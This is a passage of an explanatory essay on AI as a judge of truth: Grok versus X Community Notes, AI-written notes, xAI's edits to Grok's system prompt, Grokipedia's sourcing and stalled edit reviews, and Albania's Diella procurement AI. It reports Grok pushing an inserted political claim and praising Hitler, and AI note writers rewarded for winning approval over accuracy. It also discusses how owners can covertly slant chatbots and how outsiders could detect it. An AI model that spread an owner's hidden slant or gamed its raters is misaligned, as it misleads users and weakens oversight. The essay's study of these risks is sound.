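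In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading an AI's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When the researchers revealed which AI had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. A correct fact-check may therefore fail to persuade people who distrust the AI that wrote it.

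### Which posts get an answer

Wack and Warren compared Grok's answers with Community Notes on the same posts. They took a random tenth of the replies from January and February 2026 that asked Grok questions such as "is this true?", and dropped those about deleted posts or replies within a conversation. This left 36,675 questions about 29,294 posts. They looked up every Community Note on those posts at least seven months after users asked about them.

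| | Grok | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 30,390 answers recovered | Notes written on 4,565 posts (15.6%) and displayed on 968 (3.3%) |
| Median time | 59 seconds after the question | 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, for displayed notes |
| Can it confirm that a post is true? | Yes | Not publicly |

Community Notes was far slower than Grok and left most of the posts without a displayed note. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note, and only 55 of the 968 displayed notes appeared before anyone had asked Grok about the post.

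Part of the gap arises because X never displays notes that say a post is not misleading, however highly people rate them. Grok gave a clear verdict of true or false on 19,042 of the posts and judged 51.4% of them true. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, and raters called these helpful more often than notes that criticised a post (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). X plans to allow confirming notes to be displayed in future, according to its documentation. Wack and Warren argue that the present rule fails to help people who wrongly doubt the truth, and cite a review of 67 articles that found people are worse at recognising true news than false news.

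The rule does not explain most of the gap. Only 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false, which a note could have corrected, had a displayed note. Some of Grok's verdicts will have been wrong, but NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found similarly few notes on claims it had itself identified as false. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 93.1% of the false claims about the US midterm elections in NewsGuard's study had no note.

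Requiring agreement blocks the most notes on divisive subjects. In Wack and Warren's sample, volunteers wrote notes on 20.2% of posts about politics and government, but X displayed notes on only 2.7%. For technology, the figures were 15.2% and 5.1%. Renée DiResta, a researcher who studies election rumours, gives an example in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Some influencers claimed that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, using a screenshot of the Associated Press website taken while it was updating the results. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement all disputed this. People and AIs both proposed notes, but none got enough agreement for X to display it.

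The two systems also reach very different audiences, which matters as well as speed and coverage. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025, soon after X introduced it. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, whereas a displayed note appears to everyone who sees the post. Studies that Laprevotte cites found that notes reduce the resharing of misleading posts by 45–62%, though much of a post's audience has usually seen it before the note arrives. A mistaken note would also do more harm than a mistaken reply, which is a reason to require more agreement before displaying a note.

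The accuracy of notes is hard to compare with Grok's because researchers have tested the two on different material. One study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines found 97% of them entirely accurate. Those notes had passed a strict filter and covered a subject with good official sources, while Grok replies to almost anything users ask about. If Grok answered only the easiest tenth of questions, its accuracy would probably be much higher too.

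X has no clear way of settling disagreements between Grok and Community Notes. It displayed notes under 1.6% of the posts that Grok had judged true. More than a third of these notes added context or criticised the framing without disputing the main claim, but many of the others presumably contradicted Grok. A reader might then find a correction under the post and, further down, Grok's verdict that it is true.

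### AI writes the note and people decide

X now also combines the two approaches. Since September 2025, it has let outside developers run AI programs that research and propose notes. Human volunteers rate these notes in the usual way, so people still decide which ones X displays.

Li and Bakker tested this design with their own AI writer between November 2025 and January 2026. When enough users had flagged a post as misleading, Grok searched the web and X for evidence. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, then decided whether a note was necessary and, if so, wrote it. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People had written 1,332 notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker compared the two sets using 108,169 ratings.

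X displayed 13.1% of the AI's notes and 18.0% of the human ones. The AI had to wait for users to flag a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, against 51 for human notes), which lowers a note's score under the scoring model. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than the human ones, 0.21 against 0.18. The difference in how many would have been displayed was too small to be reliable.

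Raters near the political centre scored the AI's notes about 10 points higher than human ones on a 100-point scale. Left-leaning raters showed a similar preference, but right-leaning raters scored the AI's notes only about one point higher. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI's note 15.8% of the time and preferred the human's 13.2% of the time.

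Raters could also say what they liked or disliked about a note. They more often credited the AI with good sources and less often accused it of bias. Its clearest weakness was correcting things that needed no correction. In 36.6% of the unfavourable or lukewarm ratings of AI notes, raters said the note was unnecessary, often because the AI had taken a joke, satire or an opinion literally. The figure for human notes was 25.7%. The AI also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, and raters called its notes incorrect about as often as they did human notes.

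All of these results measure what raters thought of the notes. Li and Bakker did not have experts check whether the notes were true, and Hackenburg and colleagues found in their persuasion experiments that people were poor at noticing an AI's false claims. Community Notes raters may do better because they can open a source and have plenty of time, but the field test cannot show whether they did.

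### X's own AI writer

X's most productive note writer is now its own. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the Community Writer, a program that works as follows:

1. X supplies a list of posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether the post is true.
2. A model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note, and drops most of the others.
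3. Two versions of Grok research the post and each draft a note, or decline to.
4. Further models reject drafts that raters would probably not find helpful.
5. Volunteers rate the notes that remain, and the usual scoring model decides.
6. If the early ratings are poor, the program deletes the note, sometimes after only three ratings.

In June 2026 this program wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X displayed, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note by a person. The number of notes displayed per day rose by 86% between the introduction of AI writers and September 2026. The mixed design has therefore improved coverage considerably, but most false posts in Wack and Warren's and NewsGuard's studies still had no note, even though the figures come from after it began.

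The program learns from what raters have approved, and X allows AI writers to publish more notes if a larger share of theirs succeed. This rewards them for being clear, neutral and well sourced, but also for avoiding subjects on which raters seldom agree and for doing whatever else wins approval, whether or not it makes the notes more accurate. The scoring model offers some protection because winning over both sides of the political divide is harder than pleasing one.

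X has tried involving people earlier in the process. In its Collaborative Notes, Grok writes a draft, volunteers suggest changes and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes. Revisions generally made the notes more helpful, most of all when somebody had challenged the draft's main claim. But X displayed Collaborative Notes less often than notes written entirely by people or entirely by AI, mainly because too few people took part.

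Note writing was once spread across many separate writers, but it has become concentrated. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. DiResta found that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. There are still many volunteers, but one company now runs the scoring model, the largest note writer and Grok. It publishes the scoring code and the ratings, so outsiders can recalculate the decisions, and it has also released the Community Writer's code. The company also writes Grok's instructions, and changing them can change how Grok judges a post.

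### Whether raters are still an independent check

When Grok writes a note and a rater asks Grok whether the note is right, the rater's approval adds little. The scoring model cannot detect this. If people on both sides ask Grok and accept its answer, their ratings look like agreement between opponents, which the model gives the most weight.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose each side would approve 20% of false notes, as in the earlier example of two AI judges. If the sides judge independently, 4% of false notes get approval from both. Now suppose that both sides follow Grok in a third of cases, and that Grok endorses half of the false notes because another copy of Grok wrote them. Then about 19% of false notes get approval from both sides, nearly five times as many.

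It is unclear how often raters do this. Li and Bakker found that 2.6% of human-written notes cited Grok, so some volunteers treat it as a source, but raters don't have to mention what they consulted. Grok's answer is usually in the thread before X displays a note. But Grok's answers had a median of 44 views in Bobek and colleagues' sample, so most raters probably would not see one unless they looked for it or asked Grok themselves. If Republicans asked Grok and Democrats asked Perplexity, the two sides' ratings would stay somewhat independent, because the two AIs often disagree.

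Community Notes and professional fact-checkers also influence Grok. After a Community Note appeared under the airport video, Grok began to cite it and its answers improved. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that some of Grok's accurate answers during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East cited professional fact-checkers. Relying on people who have done the research is sensible, but it makes agreement between Grok and a note weaker evidence that both are right, and a mistaken note can mislead Grok. This may have happened in October 2025, when Grok wrongly dated new footage of a protest to 2017. *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*, a post on the website That's Nonsense, suggests that Grok had relied too much on Community Notes. Two days later, Grok was giving the right date.

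X could plant a few false notes to test whether raters still catch mistakes, as Zubeldia and colleagues did with errors in scientific papers, and remove the notes before they appear in public. Comparing notes by Grok with notes by people would show whether raters were more likely to miss Grok's errors. Raters who open the cited source or search for the original image add evidence. Even then, the AI and its checkers may depend on the same few sources. DiResta's AI writer often cannot read official election websites, because they block automated visitors, so it has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the information elsewhere.

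### Whether Grok reduced note writing

Community Notes needs people to write notes and, above all, to rate them. If users can get an answer from Grok in a minute, they may see less point in volunteering. Indicator reports on a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X in March 2025 to estimate what would have happened without it. Over the next three months, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that estimate.

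This is weak evidence that Grok was the cause. Every user got access to Grok at launch, so there was no comparable group without it. The three months before the launch also included a presidential inauguration, when political activity may have been unusually high. Renault and colleagues also noticed a substantial fall in the number of proposed notes after Grok's arrival. They suspect that people use AI instead of Community Notes, but say that their data do not show cause and effect. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to get a helpful note. This is slight evidence against Grok discouraging notes on particular posts, though Grok could still have drawn volunteers away from Community Notes as a whole.

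Community Notes had other problems that could explain a decline. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that many writers stop contributing and that the share of notes rated helpful, about 10%, was falling. People may tire of writing notes that nobody sees.

AI writers have since more than made up for any lost notes, but they cannot replace the ratings. A note needs about ten ratings before X can display it, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer. If volunteers drift away, X will have to display fewer notes, accept less agreement among raters or let an AI do the rating. Using an AI would be the easiest and fastest option, but it would remove the people who can stop a false note that Grok has written.

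## When one company writes the judge's instructions: Grok and Grokipedia

Volunteers can keep a false note by Grok off X, but nobody votes on Grok's own replies. Those depend partly on its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, writes Grok's system prompt and can edit it to change what Grok tells everybody at once, without retraining the model.

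A good accuracy score offers little protection against this. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time, and its owner makes it answer falsely on one subject that accounts for one question in a thousand. Its accuracy falls only to 94.9%, and a random test of 1,000 questions would include about one on that subject. Yet everyone who asks about the subject gets the false answer. Somebody would have to persuade or replace each of a hundred separate fact-checkers to do the same with them.

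### The changes of May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one came from a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had accused people there of pushing for such a genocide. SpaceDaily reports that when a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the topic, Grok answered that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject.

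The company's explanation partly confirmed this. xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed xAI's usual review, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It then posted the prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. The Decoder (2025) adds that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

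In July, xAI itself changed Grok's instructions. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) links the MechaHitler episode to a new instruction that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction. On 12 July the company apologised on X but gave a different cause, saying that a software update had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. It said these told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people, which led it to echo extremist users.

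Publishing the prompts helped outsiders look for a cause, but it didn't prevent the problem. If xAI's explanation is right, people who blamed the new instruction were probably looking at the wrong text. Reading a prompt is also a poor way to predict its effects. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told the US broadcaster NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts.

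Both episodes ended quickly because Grok's answers were so strange. If the May change had affected only questions about South African politics and made the answers slightly more one-sided, it might have lasted much longer.

### How people correct an entry in each encyclopedia

In October 2025, xAI gave Grok a more permanent role by launching Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), Grok writes and revises the articles and chooses their citations. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two encyclopedias handle changes.

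| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes an entry? | Volunteers | Grok, often starting from Wikipedia's text |
| Who can change it? | Most readers, directly, though some disputed pages are open only to experienced editors | Grok; readers can only suggest changes |
| Who settles a dispute? | Other volunteers, who can undo the change and discuss it | Grok, which explains its decision |
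| What can the public see? | Every change and details about who made it | Readers' requests and whether Grok approved them |

A Grokipedia reader who spots a mistake can request an edit by highlighting the passage and filling in a form, with sources if they have any. Grok then judges the request, even though it concerns Grok's own work. Grok also used to submit most of the requests itself. According to PPC Land, two automated accounts, "grok" and "Grok Editor", made 57.8% of the edit requests in one dataset.

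That dataset comes from *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). Grok had once dealt with most suggestions within minutes, but from about 24 April 2026 it neither approved nor rejected any, and 13,002 piled up. The researchers first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they tested it by asking it to add that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had sold shares to the public in June. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April* (Masnick, 2026) quotes their finding that other readers had already asked for the same update and were still waiting.

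Updates resumed in late September. Wikipedia has weaknesses too, including a shortage of volunteers, but no single person there could have stopped every correction for five months. Grokipedia's readers had a way to challenge entries, but it became useless when one company's software stopped running.

### Copied text and weaker sources

Grokipedia is only partly independent of Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly all of those available at launch, with their Wikipedia counterparts. Of these, 56% carried a notice saying that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. The articles with the notice scored an average of 90% for similarity in meaning to the Wikipedia versions. The rest averaged 77%, and some of them also copied passages word for word. For an Indian power station, both encyclopedias had the same ungrammatical phrase,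 "Commissioned on 1996".

When Grokipedia agrees with Wikipedia, therefore, it often provides no extra evidence. Grok rewrote articles on contested subjects more often. Of 2,056 articles on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93% lacked the notice, compared with 44% of all articles. The rewritten articles also drew on different sources.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources Wikipedia's editors call "generally reliable" | 12.7% | 7.7% |
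| Citations to sources they call "generally unreliable" | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites with high scores from outside raters | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The first three rows measure Grokipedia by Wikipedia's standards, which a critic of Wikipedia might reject. The last row uses a separate set of ratings and supports the same conclusion. Neither set of ratings covers most of the citations, and longer articles with more citations have more chances to include a bad one. Triedman does paid part-time work for Wikimedia Enterprise, a business connected to Wikipedia, though the study was independent of it.

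Some of Grok's sources were its own earlier answers. Grokipedia had 1,050 links to conversations between X users and Grok. Its article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt cited one in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok described what it found as partly speculative, yet a claim from that answer appeared near the top of the article, with a citation that led readers back to Grok rather than to an independent source.

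The site still has serious problems. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist Adair (2026) reviewed the entries on his own life and found 32 errors in one of them. Another confused his career with that of a baseball player of the same name. Both carried the label "fact-checked by Grok". Wikipedia's entry on Adair had no errors and was an eighth as long. One person's entries are a tiny sample, but Adair could check details that few other readers would know.

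### The case that Wikipedia is biased

Musk has called Wikipedia "Wokepedia" and an extension of "legacy media propaganda". He argues that Wikipedia decides which sources count as reliable, prefers established news organisations, and so inherits their politics. An AI could read more widely and apply one standard to every article. The content would not depend on which editors had the time and patience to win an argument.

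The complaint that Wikipedia is biased has some support. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites a study that found a mild to moderate tendency for Wikipedia to describe right-of-centre public figures more negatively than left-of-centre ones. It also cites research that traces bias to Wikipedia's editors, who are mostly Western, young, white and male. Adair thinks Grokipedia is badly written, but says it finds details Wikipedia lacks and can add balance where an article needs it. Wikipedia's article on Adair contained no criticism of his work.

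Vlahos and colleagues then tested whether Grokipedia was more neutral. They had four AI judges rate both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. The ratings ran from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour).

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% |
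| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% |

Every judge, including the model that had written Grokipedia, rated Wikipedia neutral more often. The researchers also compared the ratings with experts' assessments of each politician's party. Grokipedia was more favorable to politicians whose parties were further right on economics, by 0.22 points per standard deviation, with the parties' other positions held constant. Wikipedia showed no clear economic slant, but it was slightly more favorable to politicians whose parties supported equality for gay and transgender people (0.08 points). Grokipedia was less favorable to those politicians by about the same amount.

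Most leading models lean left of centre in other studies, so the four judges could share a bias that makes Wikipedia look neutral. Grok's verdict is some evidence against this, but studies conflict on whether Grok leans right. The instructions took their definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's own policy, although removing it changed few ratings. Nobody compared the judges' ratings with people's, and the judges differed so much in strictness that the percentages are weak evidence of how many articles are truly neutral.

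The results support Musk's claim that Wikipedia has a slant, but not his claim that Grokipedia corrects it. Grokipedia mostly adds its own slant in another direction. An AI that pointed out one-sided passages to Wikipedia's editors would keep the benefit Musk describes, and the editors could reject its bad suggestions. Readers can also benefit from comparing two encyclopedias with different slants, if they know that much of Grokipedia comes from Wikipedia.

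### When other chatbots cite Grokipedia

Few people may make that comparison, because they can get Grokipedia's content through a chatbot. Vlahos and colleagues cite tests by the Guardian in January 2026 in which the latest ChatGPT model used Grokipedia as a source. Developers could also train future models on Grokipedia. In a discussion hosted by Lawfare, DiResta treated this as a large part of the problem with the halt in updates, since a site with few readers can still pass outdated information to other AI systems.

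Suppose two chatbots and Grokipedia were each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If both chatbots repeated Grokipedia's answers on the same fifth of the questions and made independent errors on the rest, both chatbots would be wrong on 2.8% of questions (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%). If all their errors were independent, that figure would be 1%. No one has published a measure of how often chatbots share Grokipedia as a source, so the true effect could be far smaller.

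Grokipedia's original entry on DiResta said that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. DiResta calls this a fabrication in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* and traces it to a commentator whose claims Grok had relied on. A reader who checked the claim with a chatbot that also used Grokipedia might take the chatbot's answer as confirmation.

### Whether people resist a chatbot with a political leaning

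Users might protect themselves by distrusting chatbots whose politics differ from their own. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested this in two experiments with 705 Americans. They built two fact-checking chatbots from the same OpenAI model. One could search only left-leaning news sites and was told to express left-leaning principles, while the other had the same setup with right-leaning sites and principles. Both also had to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible.

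Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and then rated the headline again. In the first study they used both chatbots, and in the second they chose one. Nobody told them each chatbot's political leaning, but they saw which news outlets it used, and most identified the leaning.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
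|---|---|---|
| True, and the chatbot was right | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, but the chatbot was wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, and the chatbot was right | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, but the chatbot was wrong | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline reduced trust in the headline by about as much as a correct verdict raised it. The chatbot's politics made little difference. In the first study, people gained somewhat less trust in a true headline if both the headline and the chatbot were far from their own views, but this did not happen with false headlines. People can therefore benefit from accurate corrections by a chatbot they disagree with politically, and an owner who makes a chatbot give false answers can mislead people who disagree with its politics as well as those who agree.

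When participants could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Both chatbots were right on at least 80% of headlines, probably helped by the fact-checking sites they were required to use. An owner who wanted to mislead people could remove that requirement, and the experiments did not test what would happen then. They also measured trust immediately after the conversation, when participants may have felt that the researchers expected them to change their ratings.

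### Developer control as a security risk

The US government has argued in court that a developer's influence over its own model is dangerous. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

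In August a federal court in California had reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government was unconstitutionally retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. The two courts may still agree about the technology, because a developer can have real power over its model and a government can use that power as a pretext to punish the developer. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the appeals case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

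The majority's concern seems to apply to any company that can alter a model its customers depend on, including xAI. But if a government responds by taking control of the model, one organisation still decides how it answers. The risk falls only if someone outside that organisation can detect a change and reverse it, or switch to another system.

### Who should write the rules for what an AI believes

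An owner's instructions are often rules about whom to believe, such as which news sources an AI should treat as biased. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, first released in January 2026, the philosopher Michele Loi argues that AI models already follow unstated rules of this kind. Loi's evidence includes 2,976 ratings that six AI systems gave to short political arguments, with the same text shown under different names. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated an argument about national security 0.64 out of 1 when it was attributed to College Republicans and 0.36 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK. The two names made almost no difference to its rating of an argument about civil rights.

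One remedy is to make the AI ignore who is speaking, which Loi thinks is right for a mathematical proof that anybody can inspect, but wrong for most claims, because people have to take them partly on trust. If a tobacco executive admits that smoking is harmful, for example, the admission is stronger evidence because it goes against the executive's interests. How much stronger depends on how much the executive stood to lose by making it, and nobody could write down the right weight for every case in advance.

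Loi therefore rejects the "Platonic" approach, in which an authority fixes the standard of correct reasoning, in favour of a "Liberal" one, in which the AI would follow explicit norms that people can inspect, challenge and revise. For example, it would say where its claims came from, represent disagreements fairly and answer objections with reasons. A norm is acceptable if nobody who wants people to be able to reason together could reasonably reject it.

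This argument succeeds against a complete rulebook, but it does less to limit the power of whoever writes the rules. After May 2025, Grok's instructions were explicit and public, but xAI could still rewrite them over a weekend. Grokipedia accepted objections and gave reasons for its decisions until it stopped responding. Somebody also has to decide whether an objection is reasonable, and if the company or its AI decides, an authority is still setting the standard. Loi acknowledges that the paper covers only how an AI should reason, and leaves the outside institutions that would test its conclusions to later work.

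Flexible norms can also make manipulation harder to spot. Loi accepts that two systems following the same norms might reach different judgements because they weigh a speaker's motives differently. An owner could then present a deliberate slant as a reasonable judgement. A fixed rule is cruder, but outsiders can more easily tell when a system breaks it.

One solution is to keep the tests constant while people continue to argue about the norms. Outsiders could ask Grok the same questions every day, on baseball as well as politics, and compare its answers with earlier ones. They could also swap the names on identical arguments, as Loi did. A sudden shift would give people a reason to ask xAI what it had changed, though it would not prove that the new answers were wrong. The testers would need to keep some questions secret, because a company that knew them all could keep those answers the same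 and change the rest.

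## Government decisions: Albania's AI minister and Europe's two-person rule

Someone who distrusts Grok can switch to another chatbot, but a company bidding for a government contract has to accept whoever judges the bids. Governments usually award large contracts by *tender*. They publish what they want to buy, companies submit offers, and officials choose a winner. A dishonest official can take a bribe to choose a particular company. Albania's government plans to solve this problem with an AI. The European Union has taken almost the opposite approach to facial recognition and similar technology, and will require two people to confirm the system's result before anyone acts on it.

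### The argument for a judge that takes no bribes

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Dawn reported that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders, which Rama said would make them "100-percent corruption-free". According to Firstpost, ministries would gradually hand the awarding of tenders to Diella, leaving less room for favouritism and political interference.

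Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, which summarises a January 2026 New York Times report, gives Rama's reasoning that Albania is "a country of cousins" where it is hard to be completely fair. An official may owe a favour to a bidder's family or hope for a job at the bidder's company, whereas software has no relatives or career. It can apply the same rule to every bid and record each step, and auditing one system may be easier than watching hundreds of officials. These would be advantages even if the AI judged bids no better than an honest official.

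### What Diella may do and what it has done

Diella has less power than the title of minister suggests. According to the law firm Akin's note *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, so observers saw the appointment as symbolic. The decree, as quoted in Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, makes Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of a virtual ministry.

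Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out parts of two presidential decrees, arguing that the decrees had created a new ministry with no basis in law. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports.

In its announcement, reproduced in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), the court said that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. The majority found no ground to review the decrees. Their wording affected only the prime minister and set no general rule, the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute between state bodies, and there was no actual office-holder whose appointment the court could examine. The full reasoning,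 published a month later, describes Diella as a program for processing procurement data, with no legal capacity and no ability to act independently, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

The government therefore won partly because its AI minister, Diella, is not legally a minister. According to the court, Diella cannot have final authority over a tender because the power to award it stays with whoever the law gave it to. But the ruling does not stop an official from approving every recommendation unread. The same problem arises when a human arbitrator signs an AI's draft.

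There is no public evidence that Diella has decided any tender. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that in February 2026 it was still a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. The presentation of a new procurement model on 17 November suggests that little had changed. In the speech published on the government page *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (Media and Information Agency), Rama said that Diella was being prepared to help at every stage of a tender and that the government was ready to start building the new electronic system. In sharp contrast to the promise of September 2025, the page adds that humans will continue to make the decisions.

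Reports differ on when AI will enter the process. Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives the economy minister's target as autumn of next year, while the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* says only "within autumn". The later date is more plausible because nobody had begun to build the system as of November 2026.

Koha, however, mentions a December 2025 analysis in which experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited the AI ministry with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial. That is hard to reconcile with Rama describing the system, eleven months later, as still in preparation. Governments have also oversold such projects before. Kayser-Bril recalls Romania's "AI councillor", Ion, whose live conversation with the prime minister in 2023 turned out to have been staged.

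### The case against officials at the agency

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella and runs it along with much of the state's digital infrastructure. In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court put senior AKSHI officials under house arrest. Tirana Times identifies them as the agency's director and deputy director.

Prosecutors allege that the officials rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the authorities ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* says prosecutors accuse two men of leading a group that used violence and hostage-taking to manipulate the agency's tenders. Prosecutors also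 suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen tenders.

None of this has been proved. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials and two company owners, but they had not indicted anyone and the investigation was continuing. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, so the case is not evidence that anyone has tampered with the system. But it is relevant to Rama's argument, because the officials in charge of an AI judge could become targets for bribery.

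### Why honest software does not make a tender honest

Even if nobody can bribe the software, people decide what it reads, which rules it follows and what happens after it picks a winner.

| Stage of a tender | How someone could get round an evaluator that takes no bribes |
|---|---|
| Writing the requirements | An official describes the product so narrowly that only one company can supply it |
| Submitting bids | Threats persuade rival companies to stay out or withdraw |
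| Checking the bidders | Somebody alters a company's record in a database that the software reads |
| Scoring the bids | A developer changes the code or the training data to favour one company |
| Delivering the work | The winner supplies less than it promised, and an official signs it off |

Rama wants Diella to oversee technical requirements and budget limits as well as scoring, and to draw on more than 40 public registers. This could close some of the gaps, if the system can recognise a requirement written to suit one company. Relying on the registers would also give people a new reason to tamper with them.

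Kayser-Bril thinks an AI judge could make corruption safer for those involved. Collusion between officials and companies is risky because somebody may leave evidence or talk. If nobody can audit the system that chooses the winner, a change to its code or training data could favour a company without leaving a trace. This objection is much weaker if outsiders can inspect the system. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but IntelliNews reports that the government has not fully explained how Diella will oversee tenders. Auditors would need the code, the data and a record of every change, and AKSHI should not choose the auditors.

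Losing bidders could be the best auditors, because they know the market and want to find mistakes. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* quotes Rama as saying losers will check the process page by page. The alleged kidnapping suggests that they would need protection as well as access. Rama also announced a second AI, Gjoni, to handle a range of procurement tasks. If the same agency builds and runs both AIs, Gjoni will add little independence.

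Albania made some progress on procurement while people judged the tenders. According to Rama, 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 involved direct negotiation without competition, compared with 2.4% last year. Citing a European Commission database, he also said that 23% of contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3% in the EU in 2025. These figures measure competition more than honesty, since a rigged tender can attract several bids, but they suggest that ordinary rules can remove some opportunities for corruption without an AI judge.

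The special prosecution unit, a separate institution created in 2019 that has also arrested a former president, brought the suspicions about AKSHI to light. The January *New York Times* report, reposted by Alfapress, quotes an expert, Dr Hoxhaj, who saw the exposure as a good sign and noted that the government had not interfered. If the prosecutors are right, a body that AKSHI did not control caught what its management would have hidden. The courts can clear the officials if the prosecutors are wrong. Madison's argument for divided power applies in both cases, and a more honest evaluator inside AKSHI would not have replaced the prosecutors or the courts.

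### Two people for every match

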